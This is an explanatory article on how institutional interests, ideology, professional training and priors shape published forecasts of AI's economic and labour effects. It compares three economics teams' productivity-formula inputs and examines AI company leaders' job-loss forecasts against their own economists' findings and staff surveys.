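# How institutional and political ideology shapes published forecasts of AI's risks and effects

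## How politics and institutions can enter an AI forecast

Companies, universities, think tanks, governments, unions and churches publish widely differing forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth, jobs and human survival. The institutions' interests sometimes explain the differences. An AI company, for example, has products to sell, and a union has members whose work AI might take over. Several other factors can also make forecasts vary with the institution that publishes them.

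Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across most mental work, can differ by decades. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis, the founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May of that year, the median expert gave 2050. Hassabis runs a company that is trying to build AGI, which may affect his forecast, but the two forecasts also use different definitions. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The institute asked its panel about a system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation,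 for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

### Terms

A forecast is a claim about a future outcome that events can show to be right or wrong, and it ideally includes a date and a probability. "AI will change work" is too vague to count as a forecast, but "US unemployment will pass 10% by the end of 2030, with a probability of 15%" is specific enough. Even then, one outcome is too little to judge the accuracy of a 15% forecast, so a fair test needs many forecasts. A risk assessment is a judgment of how likely and how severe a harm is, and it may have no number or date. For example, if a company rates the danger from its new model as "low", it's hard to name an event that would prove the rating wrong.

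A conditional forecast is a forecast of one outcome that assumes another has happened. The 2050 date is conditional because it assumes that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports both conditional and unconditional forecasts. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, all things considered, but by 3.5% if AI progress was rapid.

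Superforecasters are generalists with a documented record of very accurate short-term forecasts. The term comes from research on geopolitical forecasting in the 2010s. A good record on questions that close within about a year may not carry over to questions about 2100. Ideology means a fairly stable set of beliefs and values about how society works and should work. These can be placed on the left-right scale or on another, such as trust in markets to steer new technology.

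### Five sources of difference

Institutions can reach different forecasts because of political values, material interest, professional training, selection, or their members' sincere priors. Several of these usually influence the same person.

Political values often reach a forecast through beliefs about how the economy works. Someone who wants a smaller state may also believe that tax cuts raise growth, and will then sincerely forecast faster growth after a tax cut. To separate values from forecasts, Karger and colleagues asked people what each of six policies would do to output and labour force participation, and asked separately whether they supported it.

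Material interest is what a forecaster or institution stands to gain if people believe the forecast. It can be hard to tell which forecast would serve a company's interest, because the same warning could help it with investors and hurt it with voters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Fortune (2026) observed that such statements may help to justify AI companies' valuations but have also partly caused a backlash, and cited a poll in which 26% of US voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively.

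Professional training also influences forecasts, though less visibly. Economists learn to look for "weak links", the steps in production that hold back all the others. Suppose a job consists of two tasks that each take half the day, and AI makes one of them instant. The worker can now do at most twice as much, however good the AI becomes at that task, because the other takes as long as before. The gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI researchers' large ones has little to do with left-right politics. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of it to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks.

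Selection covers differences that arise from who joins an institution or who publishes, rather than from pressure on members. If four of ten researchers put the chance of an AI disaster at 30% and the other six put it at 5%, their average is 15%. If the four then resign, the average falls to 5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI when a number of its safety researchers left. According to Fortune (2024), former employee Daniel Kokotajlo suspected that those who left shared his belief that the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it.

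A survey taken at one moment cannot separate selection from pressure. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Working at a firm may make people less worried, or firms may attract people who are already less worried. Researchers in firms were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which is some evidence against the view that employees simply repeat their employer's sales pitch.

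Forecasters can also reasonably start from different priors. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering the evidence in question. One forecaster may start from past inventions, which often took decades to show up in national output, and another from the thought that no earlier invention could do research by itself.

### Where these influences act

The choice of question can shape a forecast before anyone calculates anything. O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster. They criticise an earlier survey, by an organisation focused on existential risk, for asking researchers to put a probability on that outcome. The two questions can give very different impressions of the same researcher, who might put the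 probability of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation. The impression the public gets therefore depends partly on what the survey's designers care about.

The next stage is choosing the inputs. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes published forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade, and attributes the range to three assumptions. Even economists who use the same productivity formula have published results that differ by a factor of about ten. Forecasters' training and priors probably have most of their influence at this stage, because the data leave room for judgment about how many tasks AI will take on and how soon.

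A forecaster also has to choose a scenario. In Karger and colleagues' "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. An institution that publishes only what would follow from such a scenario has made an honest conditional forecast, but readers who forget the condition are left with a frightening or thrilling picture.

Politics can also enter through the choice of headline number. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes a table with several results from one 2023 Goldman Sachs report: 300 million full-time jobs worldwide exposed to AI and, for the United States, 7% of employment substituted, 63% complemented and 30% unaffected. A union and a technology lobby could each take an accurate headline from that list. Results can also be misreported without any political motive. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the introduction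 to its expert panel after readers pointed out that it had presented answers as plain probabilities when the question was about what panel members would later judge.

Institutions can also influence forecasts at the last step, when they decide what to publish. Tom Cunningham, who compiled the table of growth forecasts, had earlier worked on OpenAI's economic research team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED report in which four anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. According to Gizmodo, Cunningham wrote in a parting message that the team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Anonymous testimony and a denial don't settle the matter, but if a company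 publishes its optimistic findings and withholds the pessimistic ones, the public record will be skewed even if every researcher has been honest.

### How honest people can go on disagreeing

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, shows that people can keep disagreeing without being biased. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

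*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Ana gives the claim a probability of 20% and Ben gives it 0.1%, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Ana's odds double from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of about 33%. Ben's double from 1:999 to 2:999, or about 0.2%. Both have updated correctly, but they are further apart in percentage points than before.

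| Independent pieces of such evidence | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 20% |
| 16 | 99.99% | 98.5% |

Ben needs eight pieces of evidence to reach Ana's starting point. With enough evidence the two converge, but for forecasts about the long-term future, that evidence may not arrive for decades. Their starting points are also realistic. In a Forecasting Research Institute project, one group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%.

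The example assumes that Ana and Ben agree on how strong the evidence is, but people often disagree about that. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) gives the case of someone with great confidence in American elections, who will be more suspicious of a report of vote-rigging than a person with less confidence. That suspicion can be rational. But motives are also hardest to see in judgments like this, because someone who simply dislikes a finding can call its source unreliable too.

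### What would count as motivated forecasting

Motivated forecasting means letting the conclusion one wants influence the forecast one makes or publishes. Yang argues that an observer has to look at how the forecaster reached a number, since an honest prior and a motive can lead to the same one. A motivated analyst searches harder when the results are unwelcome, and judges a method by whether it gives the favoured answer. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) built an experiment on another clue, whether the order of the evidence affects what people believe. Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, so a person who follows it should end at the same belief in any order. If the order matters, one piece of evidence may have changed how the person wanted to read the next.

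Outsiders rarely get to watch a forecaster at work. They can look for three kinds of evidence in the results.

Researchers' politics can be linked to their results even when the data and the question are fixed. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examined 71 research teams that had all received the same data and been asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects, and teams that opposed it more negative ones, mostly because they had built their statistical models differently. Differences in data therefore can't explain the pattern. The study doesn't establish a motive, however, because the researchers' politics were not randomly assigned and there is no record of why they dropped one model and kept another.

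Once outcomes are known, another kind of evidence is whether a forecaster's errors favour their own political side. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, looked up the political affiliations of professional forecasters in a Wall Street Journal survey. According to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025), they used campaign donations, voter registration and employment history, and the forecasts ran from 1986 to 2023. Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters did, and were less accurate. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made similar predictions. There was no such gap in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates.

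In Kay and colleagues' model, forecasters combine noisy data with priors that politics has influenced. Because growth data are especially noisy, forecasters give their priors more weight. Kay and colleagues do not conclude that the Republicans deliberately skewed their forecasts. So errors that lean one way are good evidence that ideology has affected a forecast, but weaker evidence that the forecaster meant to persuade.

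The strongest sign of such a wish is a forecast that changes when the forecaster's incentives change. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* (Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow, 2024) studies the 2016 referendum on whether Britain should leave the European Union. It begins with a model in which a forecaster gains if voters choose the policy the forecaster prefers, but loses reputation if caught in a lie. The safest lie is about the option that will probably lose, as Leave was expected to in 2016, because nobody will see how that option would have turned out.

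The forecasts fit the model fairly well. Financial firms, which stood to lose from Brexit, overestimated its short-term damage to growth by 0.73 percentage points more than other forecasters, while the two groups' forecasts for Remain did not differ. Among the financial firms, those that newspapers had quoted more often overestimated the damage by a further 0.4 points. The bias had nearly vanished by the end of 2016. Honest forecasters learning from new data could also produce that decline, but the link with press coverage is harder to explain as honest error, since a firm's fame should not affect its view of the economy. The evidence is weakened by the lack of individual forecasts for Leave from before the vote, which led Bizzotto and colleagues to use forecasts from a few days after it.

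These methods are harder to apply to AI. Nobody can yet check the errors in a forecast for 2100, and many AI forecasts depend on a scenario that may never occur. In the Brexit model, forecasters lose least by lying in forecasts of that kind. Comparing the same researchers' forecasts before and after they join an AI company would be more practical and would remove some of the effect of selection.

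### Motive and accuracy

A forecaster's motive is a reason to check a forecast, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong. Suppose a company would announce that AI is about to transform the economy whether or not this was true. The announcement is equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' rule it should neither raise nor lower a reader's odds that the claim is true. O'Donovan and colleagues are right to urge scepticism towards people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake, but a sceptic who has set aside the company's word still has to weigh its data and argument.

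Forecasters with a large stake are sometimes fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters, who had no commercial stake, underestimated it most. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as most of what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Todd's comparison concerns the speed of technical progress, and the same leaders could still be badly wrong about jobs or safety.

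## Three economics teams use one productivity formula and reach different forecasts

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth usually come from different models, so it is hard to tell where the forecasters disagree. A formula from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu makes this easier, because it has only four inputs and other economists have put their own numbers into it. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024, used the formula to forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.66% over ten years. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual measure of technology's contribution to growth. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) arrived at 6.8% over the same period. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, calculated gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% by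 2030 in three scenarios.

### How the formula works

*TFP gain = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those tasks for which AI is profitable × average cost saving × labour share*

A task is exposed if AI could do it or greatly speed it up. The formula includes the labour share, the part of a task's value that goes to wages, because it counts only savings on labour. The multiplication follows from Hulten's theorem. When one part of an economy becomes cheaper to run, productivity in the whole economy rises, to a first approximation, by the cost saving times that part's share of gross domestic product (GDP). If tasks worth 10% of GDP become 20% cheaper, productivity rises by about 2%.

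For every $100 of GDP, Acemoglu counts $20 as coming from tasks exposed to AI. Firms find AI profitable for 23% of that, or $4.60. Wages make up 53.5% of the $4.60, about $2.46, and AI saves 27% of those wages, about 66 cents. Aghion and Bunel start with $60 of exposed tasks. AI is profitable for half of that, or $30. Wages make up 57% of the $30, or $17.10, and AI saves 40% of those wages, or $6.84.

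Korinek and colleagues multiply four similar terms but define them differently. They use the share of work that AI actually does instead of the share of tasks for which AI is profitable. If AI can review contracts but firms use it for only four contracts in ten, the share of work it does is 40%. They also measure savings in logarithms, so a log saving of 0.45 cuts a task's cost by 36%. Their "substantial" scenario gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%, and their "extreme" scenario gives 14.4%. The multiplication is an approximation, and their full model gives 3.1% and 13.4%, respectively.

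| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share profitable (or, for Korinek, in use) | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving (for Korinek, in logs) | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
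| Percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The yearly figures come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that compares the three papers. They make the different horizons comparable but don't show when the growth happens. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. In the extreme scenario, TFP grows by 7.3% in the year to 2030, compared with 1% without AI.

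Only the first two teams made full forecasts. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say the scenarios are not predictions, so each is a conditional forecast. Their modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's result, and they describe their substantial scenario as comparable in size to Aghion and Bunel's.

### The tenfold gap

Aghion and Bunel's forecast is about 10.3 times Acemoglu's. Their exposed share is 3.0 times as large as his, their profitable share 2.2 times, their cost saving 1.5 times and their labour share 1.07 times. On a logarithmic scale, which lets the four contributions be added, the exposed share accounts for 47% of the gap, the profitable share for 33%, the cost saving for 17% and the labour share for 3%. If Acemoglu used their 60% exposed share and kept his other inputs, his forecast would rise from 0.66% to 2.0%. Using their 50% profitable share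 as well would raise it to 4.3%.

The small difference in the labour share is probably an accident. Aghion and Bunel say they kept Acemoglu's value, which they give as 0.57. With that value, Acemoglu's inputs produce 0.71%, the figure AI Frontiers quotes. Acemoglu seems to have revised the number later.

For the other three inputs, Aghion and Bunel give ranges that they consider consistent with the literature: 18.5% to 68% for exposure, 23% to 80% for profitability and 27% to 40% for the cost saving. Together, these ranges produce between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but the midpoints of their ranges would give about 0.43. The 0.68 estimate uses an exposure figure near the top of its range and a cost saving at the top of its range. Acemoglu's numbers are at or near the bottom of all three ranges, partly because Aghion and Bunel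 used two of his figures as lower limits.

### How much work AI can affect

Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated job tasks by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could significantly reduce the time they take. According to Solar Daily, the researchers worked at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Gmyrek and colleagues, writing for the International Labour Organization, found a similar 18.5% in advanced countries. Aghion and Bunel instead took 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities jobs require rather than tasks.

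The support for 60% is fairly weak. Pizzinelli and colleagues did not measure a share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the two shares are similar as long as exposed tasks aren't concentrated in a few sectors. They also give no reason for preferring abilities to tasks. The figure is close to the 62.4% of US workers whom Korinek and colleagues count in management, professional, sales and office jobs. Korinek and colleagues treat all of that work as the most that AI could affect without advances in robotics.

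But 20% now looks low for a ten-year forecast. Korinek and colleagues treat 20% as the low end of what Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible, and 50% as near the high end. They also report that by late 2025, people were making significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on tasks that made up about 14% of work time, even though the measure counts assistance at half weight and ignores tasks with little use. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compared Acemoglu's paper with Anthropic's usage data and found that in both, the tasks AI reaches account for about 18–20% of wages. One company's customers are an imperfect guide to the economy, but their use had already come close to the share Acemoglu assumed for the whole decade.

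### How much of it AI will take on

The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), a team that included researchers from MIT and IBM. It is their estimate of the share of computer-vision tasks, which involve interpreting images, that US firms could do more cheaply with AI at current costs. Aghion and Bunel object that by using this number, Acemoglu assumes the price of AI will stay the same for ten years. They also object that computer vision may be a poor guide to AI that writes text and code.

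Svanberg and colleagues also projected that if costs fall by half every year, AI becomes profitable for about 80% of the tasks within ten years. Aghion and Bunel assumed a slower decline of 22% a year, which Besiroglu and Hobbhahn had estimated for computing costs, and got about 50%. Aghion and Bunel have the better case here because they use the same study as Acemoglu and drop only its least plausible assumption, although their number is still based on computer vision.

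A firm may also take years to adopt something profitable. Korinek told Michigan Public, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), that AI that "can do amazing things but nobody uses" has no economic impact. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau data showing that 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% if larger employers count for more. Because those firms use it for only some of their work, the team estimated that in mid-2026 AI was used for just 10% of the work it could affect. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) accounts for the delay by adding a timeline to Acemoglu's framework, based on how comparable technologies spread. So 50% may be a reasonable estimate of where AI will be profitable but too high as a forecast of use.

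### How much AI saves

Both teams based their estimates of cost savings on a few experiments. Noy and Zhang found a gain of 40% for professionals on writing tasks, and Peng and colleagues found 55.8% for programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found 14% for customer-service workers in the first month and about 25% after three months. Acemoglu left out the programmers because their task was very narrow, and averaged 40% and 14% to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 40% matches the average of 55.8%, 40% and 25%. Most of the difference therefore comes from including the programmers, and the rest from using the later customer-service figure. The later figure seems the better choice for a ten-year forecast, since workers need time to learn a tool.

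Aghion and Bunel treat a rise in output per hour as an equal cut in cost, which slightly overstates the saving. A worker who produces 40% more per hour costs about 29% less per unit of output, because 1/1.4 is about 0.71.

The experiments are also dated. The customer-service pilot began in November 2020, according to *Economic Impacts of AI*, Aghion's 2024 slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Its AI only suggested replies, which workers could ignore. In the more recent data that Korinek and colleagues cite, people delegate the whole task in about half of their use of Claude's chat app and about three quarters of their use of Claude through other software.

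Korinek and colleagues take log gains of 0.30 to 0.45 from newer field trials and studies of leading firms, which correspond to 35–57% more output per hour. If Acemoglu's 27% and Aghion and Bunel's 40% are also gains in output per hour, the first is below this range and the second is inside it.

Adhikari finds that AI makes tasks nine to twelve times faster in Anthropic's usage data, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in laboratory experiments. That difference accounts for most of a roughly sixteenfold gap between forecasts. The usage figures are probably too high for the economy as a whole, because people use AI for the tasks it does best, and chat records may not show how long they spend checking the results.

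The mid-2026 readings allow a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. With 14% of work affected, AI doing 10% of that work, a log gain of 0.35 and a labour share of 60%, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 0.3% since 2024. In about two years, that is nearly half the gain Acemoglu forecast for ten. The 10% figure is a judgment, and nobody has observed the gain directly in productivity statistics, but AI's spread would now have to slow for Acemoglu's forecast to hold.

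### What all three calculations leave out

The formula measures cheaper production of existing goods and services and leaves out discoveries that AI makes possible. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), criticised Acemoglu for excluding better science because the gains might take more than ten years to arrive. If large gains came in years 10 to 15, the blog argued, his paper would be misleading even if it was literally correct. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the stronger claim that faster research alone could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their estimate, and say the estimate may therefore be a lower bound.

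Korinek and colleagues do include research, but find that it adds very little by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Physical work such as laboratory experiments still slows research, and the benefits of research take decades to build up. Their model leaves out the loop in which AI research improves AI itself, so they also call this result a likely lower bound.

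TFP also leaves out the extra machines and buildings that firms buy when AI makes investment more profitable. In the extreme scenario, a TFP gain of 13.4% becomes a GDP gain of 32%. Acemoglu's GDP forecast, which Solar Daily reports as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, is also larger than his TFP forecast. Comparing one team's GDP forecast with another's TFP forecast will therefore mislead readers about whether the teams disagree.

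### Do the economists' commitments explain their inputs?

All three teams include people with well-known views or an interest in the subject. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology has made most people better off only when workers and citizens had enough power to influence how it was used. Philippe Aghion is best known for work on innovation as the source of growth, and he co-chaired the French government's commission on AI, which reported in March 2024. Simon Bunel works at the Banque de France.

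Anton Korinek leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI. He also lists an affiliation with the University of Virginia in Korinek (2026), *Transformative AI*, his slides for a Bank of England talk. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) identifies another of the paper's economists, Peter McCrory, as an Anthropic employee. Charles Jones is a professor at Stanford. The paper's title page lists the Anthropic Institute as publisher and gives no employer for the remaining two, Szymon Sacher and Tess Cotter.

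These facts are easy to fit to the results, but they could have fitted other results too. A critic of the technology industry forecasts little growth, a theorist of innovation forecasts more, and an AI company publishes the largest number. But someone who fears that employers will use AI to replace workers might well expect them to replace many, and so forecast more growth. Aghion warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing and could hold back growth, so he might have made a low forecast.

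A stricter test compares each commitment with the input it should affect. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have written about "so-so" automation, which is good enough to replace workers but saves little money. If that idea had produced Acemoglu's low forecast, the cost saving should account for the largest share of the gap with Aghion and Bunel, but it accounts for only about a sixth. Acemoglu's low exposure figure came from a study co-written by OpenAI researchers. Acemoglu's doubts about the speed of adoption fit the inputs better. In a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, Acemoglu wrote of "huge uncertainty" and said that useful applications did not exist yet and would take time to spread through complex organisations.

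The timing gives some reason to suspect that Aghion's earlier views mattered. His April 2024 slides already concluded that AI had "a high growth potential". The June paper then notes that the formula's result is of the same order of magnitude as the French commission's, a match that may have made further checking seem unnecessary. However, the formula gave a lower figure than either of Aghion and Bunel's other estimates, which were 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points a year, based on comparisons with electricity and computers. If they had used the 80% profitability figure from the same study, the formula would have given 1.1 points, near the middle of that historical range. They also left out research, the channel that Aghion's theory emphasises most.

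Aghion and Bunel's three main inputs are all higher than Acemoglu's, but this is weak evidence of a pattern, since three coin tosses would all land the same way one time in four. Their paper was also partly a reply to Acemoglu's, so they had reason to look for places where his numbers were too low.

Anthropic's interest should show most clearly in the gain per task, since a large gain would advertise its product. Korinek and colleagues had an estimate from conversations with Claude of a log gain of 1.6, or about a fivefold speed-up, but started their scenarios at about a quarter of 1.6. Using the full 1.6 would raise the TFP gain in even the modest scenario from 0.7% to about 3.8%.

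Before joining Anthropic, Korinek published scenarios as a University of Virginia economist in which annual GDP growth reached up to 18%, according to AI Frontiers. The extreme scenario at Anthropic peaks at 15.4%. The models and horizons differ, and this is only one person, but there is no sign that joining the company raised the numbers. Anthropic more likely hired someone who already took very fast growth seriously.

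The teams also overlap. Jones wrote an influential paper on AI and growth with Aghion, and still drew heavily on it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). In separate work, Jones and Tonetti find that automation will speed up growth over the next 75 years but that the acceleration is "remarkably slow". Acemoglu commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper. Three overlapping teams are too few for a statistical test like the immigration experiment's comparison of 71 teams. They do show that most of the tenfold gap comes from two inputs for which the evidence was thin in 2024. That left plenty of room for the economists' priors to shape their forecasts, while explanations based on their politics and employers are mostly after the fact.

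### The calculator as a remedy

The MIT Stone Center's calculator lets readers set each input to one team's value or their own, change the number of years and switch between the two sets of definitions. This helps counter motivated forecasting, because someone who dislikes a result has to say which number is wrong. For example, a reader who rejects Acemoglu's forecast as too pessimistic can see that replacing only the cost saving with Aghion and Bunel's raises the forecast to just under 1%. The center also invites people to submit new studies and has added the Anthropic paper to its original comparison of two.

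The calculator is much less useful for showing which numbers are right. Users can enter a guess as easily as a measurement, without saying how probable it is, so a motivated user can adjust the inputs until they get the answer they prefer. Setting each input separately can also hide how the inputs depend on each other. For example, if AI spreads from the tasks it does best to those it does less well, a higher exposed share should come with a lower average saving.

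Acemoglu co-directs the center that produced the calculator, and the center's website promotes *Power and Progress*. The calculator opens with Acemoglu's values. People who adjust a number from a starting point often adjust too little, so this default could pull users towards the low forecast. But the page displays the rival inputs just as prominently and includes an explanation of how they were converted.

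A user who thinks the formula itself is wrong needs a different tool. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts the model of Korinek and colleagues online and shows effects on jobs, unemployment and growth. *GATE* (2025), another adjustable growth model, lets users change the returns to research and how much AI and human work depend on each other. Such tools can represent more kinds of disagreement, but they have many more settings, so it is harder to see which setting produced a result. The four-input formula is most useful for finding the study that two forecasters should argue about. The disagreement between Acemoglu and the team of Aghion and Bunel calls for better measurements of how much work AI can affect and how quickly firms will find it worth using.

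## AI companies' forecasts and their assessments of their own risks

The heads of AI companies rarely publish the calculations behind their forecasts, so outsiders can't examine the inputs as they can with Acemoglu's. But they can follow a forecast over time and compare it with the views of the company's own economists and staff. Anthropic is a good company to study this way because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a well-known forecast about jobs, its economists publish research on the same question, and the company rates the danger from its own models.

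### Amodei's forecast about jobs

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that within one to five years AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment up to between 10% and 20%. The quoted words are Lichtenberg's (2026) paraphrase in the Fortune article *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong about...*. The forecast includes numbers and a period, May 2026 to May 2030, but uses "could" instead of a probability. If unemployment is still 5% in June 2030, Amodei can therefore say that 10% was a real possibility that didn't happen.

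The later statements by Amodei that Lichtenberg quotes are harder to test because none includes a new date or percentage. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass with no work or very low pay. In May he was milder and spoke of AI multiplying what workers produce. In June he argued that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

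In the milder version from May, Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and become ten times as productive. He invoked the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource more efficient to use can increase the total amount people use. Suppose a law firm's junior staff can each review ten times as many contracts as before. The firm needs the same number of staff if clients now want ten times as many reviews, but only half as many staff if clients want five times as many reviews. Depending on demand, the same AI can therefore cause no job losses or losses as large as those Amodei warned of in 2025.

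Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is more confident about demand. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He expected AI to change everyone's job, and told CNN the following month that higher productivity would lead to job losses only if the world ran out of ideas. Huang gave no date or unemployment rate either, so their disagreement, as stated, can't be tested against what happens. Both of their companies earn more when businesses spend more on AI. That shared interest can't explain why only one of them forecasts heavy job losses.

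### McCrory's finding and the time left

In a July 2026 essay drawing on 18 months of Anthropic's research, Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", at least not yet. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. McCrory also found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. He attributed this partly to AI's uneven abilities. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its errors.

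McCrory was writing about two months into a four-year forecast period, although the headline of Lichtenberg's article says he explained why Amodei was wrong. How much his finding should lower confidence in the forecast depends on whether job losses would come suddenly or gradually. Suppose a reader had given the forecast a 20% chance of being right. If the losses would come suddenly, at a random point in the four years, there was a 96% chance of seeing none yet even if the forecast was right, so the reader should lower that 20% only to about 19%. If they would build up gradually, with an even chance of being visible by the time McCrory wrote, the reader should lower it to about 11%.

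Lichtenberg's case is stronger against Amodei's claims about the present. If AI were already replacing junior consultants, lawyers and financial analysts at the pace Amodei described on television in November 2025, unemployment in exposed occupations should have started to diverge. The finding that it had not is good evidence against rapid replacement in 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2029.

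McCrory himself forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. Both men could be right, but only if unemployment rose by almost six percentage points between July 2027 and May 2030. It rose by about five points in under two years around the 2008 financial crisis, so this is possible, but it would take an unusually severe shock.

The unemployment rate can also miss the kind of loss Amodei described. A graduate who can't find an office job and goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed. Anthropic's own hiring is an early example of how junior jobs can become scarcer without layoffs. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that entry-level recruits fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, and that about a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. But the share can fall while the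 number of junior recruits rises, if the company is growing fast enough. Anthropic also uses AI far more heavily than most employers.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Amodei's expectations are common within his company. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded to their survey, compared with 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The survey's five economists, including McCrory, also wrote the growth scenarios that Anthropic published.

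Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary in Korean, describes two polls from August 2026. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its staff, and 1,334 people from all departments answered. Respondents were asked when AI would be technically able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for them.

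Several details affect how to read the 91% and the 39%:

- Morning Consult's respondents had signed up to an online panel. Such a panel has no response rate in the usual sense, because the pollster does not start from a random sample of the population.
- The 91% covers only the employees who answered. If they were half of the staff, and only 60% of the other half agreed, the figure for the whole company would be about 76%.
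- Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12–21% did so, depending on the question. The analysis leaves them out. With them included, the 39% would be roughly 31–34%.
- Morning Consult asked half of the public about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the staff answered for 2030.
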